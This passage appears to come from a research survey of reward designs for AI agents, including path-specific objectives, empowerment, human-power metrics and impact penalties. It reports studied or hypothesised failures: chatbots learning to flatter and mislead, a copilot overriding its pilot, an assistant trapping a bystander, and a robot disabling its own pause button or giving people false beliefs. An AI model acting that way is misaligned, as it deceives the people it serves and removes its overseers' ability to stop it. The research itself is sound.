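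ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy π only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. In the support example, this rule would probably allow repairs, which a user should welcome both before and after talking to the assistant. It would exclude persuasion that only the persuaded user endorses. But for Bob it allows only inaction, because his two possible selves disagree.

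Inaction isn't always the better choice. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe someone who dreads exercise until a coach gets them started, and then loves it. Most people would see the coach's influence as help. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between being very cautious and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the developer knows all of a person's possible preferences and what would happen if the system did nothing. Real developers know much less, so their choice is harder. The model also has no direct way to express a wish to change, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Such a wish could sometimes settle which influence is legitimate.

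### Tests on language models

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of path-specific objectives on language models. The closest experiment is *MONA*, which removes reward that comes through later steps but not reward that comes through a chosen variable, such as a person's beliefs. *MONA* describes predicted clicks as a special case of its method in which approval entirely replaces the reward from the environment.

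In the *MONA* loan task, the agent learned to influence even a frozen model, so freezing another actor doesn't protect it if its decisions still depend on what the agent writes. A path-specific objective would instead have to use the decision the frozen model would have made after reading some default text.

Researchers could test this directly with simulated users. They could train a chatbot on the ratings of gullible users, as Williams and colleagues did, but calculate each rating as if the user's judgement had stayed at its default. They could then see whether the chatbot still learned to flatter and mislead, and whether it also stopped teaching.

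## Making other actors' freedom part of the reward

A path-specific objective gives an agent no reason to rescue someone who has fallen into a river. Developers can give it one by adding a reward term that depends on what happens to other people, such as how well they fare later or how much they are able to do.

### Counting other people's future reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give the example of students who use a shared kitchen after a robot has finished there. The robot earns its ordinary reward r₁ at every step, and at the last step its reward also includes the students' prospects:

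α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent finishes, F(s′) measures how good that state is for the others, and γ discounts future rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and the others' prospects, respectively.

The agent doesn't know exactly what the others want, so it uses several possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). A value function gives the total future reward somebody can expect from a given state. The table shows three versions of F and what each led to in a grid example where an agent plays with a doll and leaves it for others.

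| Version | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ P(V) V(s′) | Close to most of the others |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| No negative change | Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was at the start, s₀ |

The first two versions reward help and penalize harm, while the third only penalizes harm. Another variant counts how many of their tasks the other actors can still start.

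In a simulated kitchen, an agent trained without the extra term left the fridge open, which spoiled the next agent's ingredients. The average version prevented this. An older method, based only on what the acting agent itself could do later, also prevented it but sometimes did worse when the next agent had different abilities.

In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested two agents working at the same time. Each had to make a box in a factory with only one key, and each step lowered the agent's reward by 1. The first agent's reward included α₂ times the second agent's reward.

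| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. A little care is enough to prevent most of the harm here, and more care only shifts the waiting from one agent to the other.

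The same idea can change the ranking in the support-ticket example. Suppose a user's future reward is 1 with a working router and 0 without. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, Teach scores 0.70 + 0.70α₂ and Restrict scores 0.92 + 0.20α₂, so Teach ranks first when α₂ exceeds 0.44. In the no-negative-change version, this threshold is ten times as high, because the user starts with only a 10% chance of a working router and a repair therefore adds just 0.10 to F.

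This calculation assumes that the company knows what the user wants and can check whether they got it. In that case, the company could reward repairs directly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic value functions and how to compare rewards that different people measure on different scales.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a way of valuing a person's freedom without knowing their goals. It measures how much the person's own actions can affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a definition from 2005:

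E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions, and S_T is the state after T steps. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions provide about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If the person can reliably reach any of n states, E is log₂ n. Someone facing eight open doors to eight different rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. Locking four of the doors leaves 2 bits, and if every door led to the same room, the person would have 0 bits.

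Du and colleagues add this quantity, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's ordinary reward. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the person's goal. The empowerment assistant freed the person to reach the goal in every trial. Another assistant tried to infer the goal from a list of candidates. When the list had two goals and one was right, it also succeeded every time, and it took 2.6 steps instead of 4.8. But it succeeded only 55% of the time when the right goal was missing from the list. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then stood beside the block and gave no further clues.

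Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that shared the controls. People succeeded in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included a rough measure of empowerment, compared with 17% when it didn't. But if empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering keeps more options open than landing does, so an assistant rewarded only for preserving people's options can prevent them from using those options.

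Myers, Ellis and colleagues make a similar point in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stop people having children. Their measure, effective empowerment, depends on what the person actually tends to do:

E[Σ_t γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)]

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state that follows a random number of steps later. They prove that, with a long enough horizon, the square root of this quantity is at most a constant times the person's average reward. Raising the quantity therefore raises a lower bound on that average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so it does not guarantee anything for a person with one particular goal.

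Assistants trained this way scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, playing with simulated partners. Assistants that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3, and the method of Du and colleagues did no better.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives a programmer little influence over the program. The model should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

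To create training examples, the method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold, and the assistant learns to produce that continuation and stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.30. The first three multiply to 0.81 and all four to 0.24, so the assistant learns to write the first three and stop.

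When a language model played the programmer, this training nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the trained assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted. But the trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so the study can't show whether people valued having more control or just fewer interruptions.

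In this training, the assistant imitates recorded programs and isn't rewarded for anything a person does, so it can't gain by influencing a programmer. That is reassuring, but it also means the experiment doesn't test what a language model would learn if its reward depended on a real person's empowerment.

### Helping one person by blocking another

An assistant that increases one person's empowerment may reduce someone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this in small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that earned reward only for the user's empowerment. The user and the bystander weren't competing, since each earned a separate reward and both could stand on the goal at once.

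In one grid, the assistant pushed a box that trapped the bystander in a hallway, though moving out of the way would have helped the user just as much. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. The researchers tried four measures of the user's empowerment or choice, and the bystander was worse off under all of them. Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't solve the problem. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

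When the researchers moved the keys and goals around in the hallway grid, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and stopped the assistant from pushing the box. A reward for one person's freedom can therefore create an incentive to restrict another's, but the researchers designed the grids around a bottleneck, so these figures don't show how common the problem would be elsewhere.

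Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which would be hard in a hospital or on a busy street.

### Adding up power over people

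A plain sum lets an agent take options from one person whenever another gains more. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a total that makes this harder. They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want to reach. Their robot doesn't guess which goal the person has. For each goal in a wide range, it estimates the probability V_g that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for mistakes, habits and what the person expects others to do. The person's power in bits is

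W = log₂ X, where X = Σ_g V_g²

Squaring the probabilities favours goals a person can achieve reliably. A person who can achieve either of two goals for certain has X = 2, or 1 bit, while a person with a 50% chance at each of four goals has X = 1, or 0 bits.

The robot's reward at each moment is −(Σ_h 1/X_h)^η, where the sum is over people and η is slightly more than 1, which discourages large swings in power over time. The robot therefore tries to keep the sum low. The examples in this table are invented:

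| Number of goals each person can achieve for certain | Sum of 1/X |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.000 |
| 1 and 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1, 5 and 5 | 1.4 |

The first two rows show the protection that Heitzig and Potham intended. If two people have two options each, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's last choice. But the last two rows show that gains to two people can outweigh one person's loss, so in a large population, small benefits to many people could still outweigh the loss of one person's last choice.

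Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in several situations. It would label its buttons and commit to doing what the labels promise, because it models people as assuming the worst about anything it hasn't committed to. It would avoid overwhelming people with choices. With the squared probabilities above, it would offer about e^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the best one, so about six options if β is 2. If people gave the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation twice before obeying.

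More worryingly, the robot might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them achieve more goals. It might also disable its own pause button if it considered itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power, but suggest a penalty for creating false expectations.

Rewarding an agent for other people's power gives it an incentive to affect them, which could include deceiving them for their own good. That would still be manipulation. A path-specific objective would remove this incentive. Keeping it gives the agent a reason to help people, but also a reason to exploit any mistake in how their power is measured. The agent's behaviour can therefore only be as good as the measure, as with the penalties on persuasion strategies in the courtroom game.

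There is little experimental evidence on the full proposal. Heitzig and Potham tested it in one small grid, where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved aside. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot divides power between people.

### Penalizing impact instead

Another approach is to penalize an agent for changing the world at all. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a family of such penalties that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied in 2019:

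r − βd(s′, b)

Here r is the ordinary reward, d measures how far the new state s′ is from a baseline state b, and β scales the penalty. The penalty is the same no matter who made the change. If the baseline doesn't include what other people do, the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping them.

Suppose an assistant loses 0.5 reward for each account setting that differs from the baseline, and a user is about to change one. The assistant can block the change or do nothing.

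| Baseline | User would have made the change anyway | User learned how from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Blocking saves 0.5 | Blocking saves 0.5 |
| What would have happened had the assistant never acted | Blocking costs 0.5 | Blocking saves 0.5 |
| What will happen if the assistant does nothing now | Blocking costs 0.5 | Blocking costs 0.5 |

With the first baseline, the assistant has an incentive to keep users from changing anything. With the second, it has no incentive to block what they would have done without it, but it does have one to stop them from using what it taught them. The third removes both incentives but can fail to count delayed harm. For example, if the assistant has already started a faulty update, doing nothing now lets the update run, so the baseline includes the damage.

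A reward for other people's prospects depends on whether a change is good or bad for somebody, so it doesn't penalize change as such. But it can lead an agent to obstruct people. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through. If the agent gives the owner's losses a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If it gives them a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, which lowers its reward by 50, because the next person's shortcut would count as a loss of 200. That person then has to take the longer path, even though the agent gives their interests the same weight as its own.
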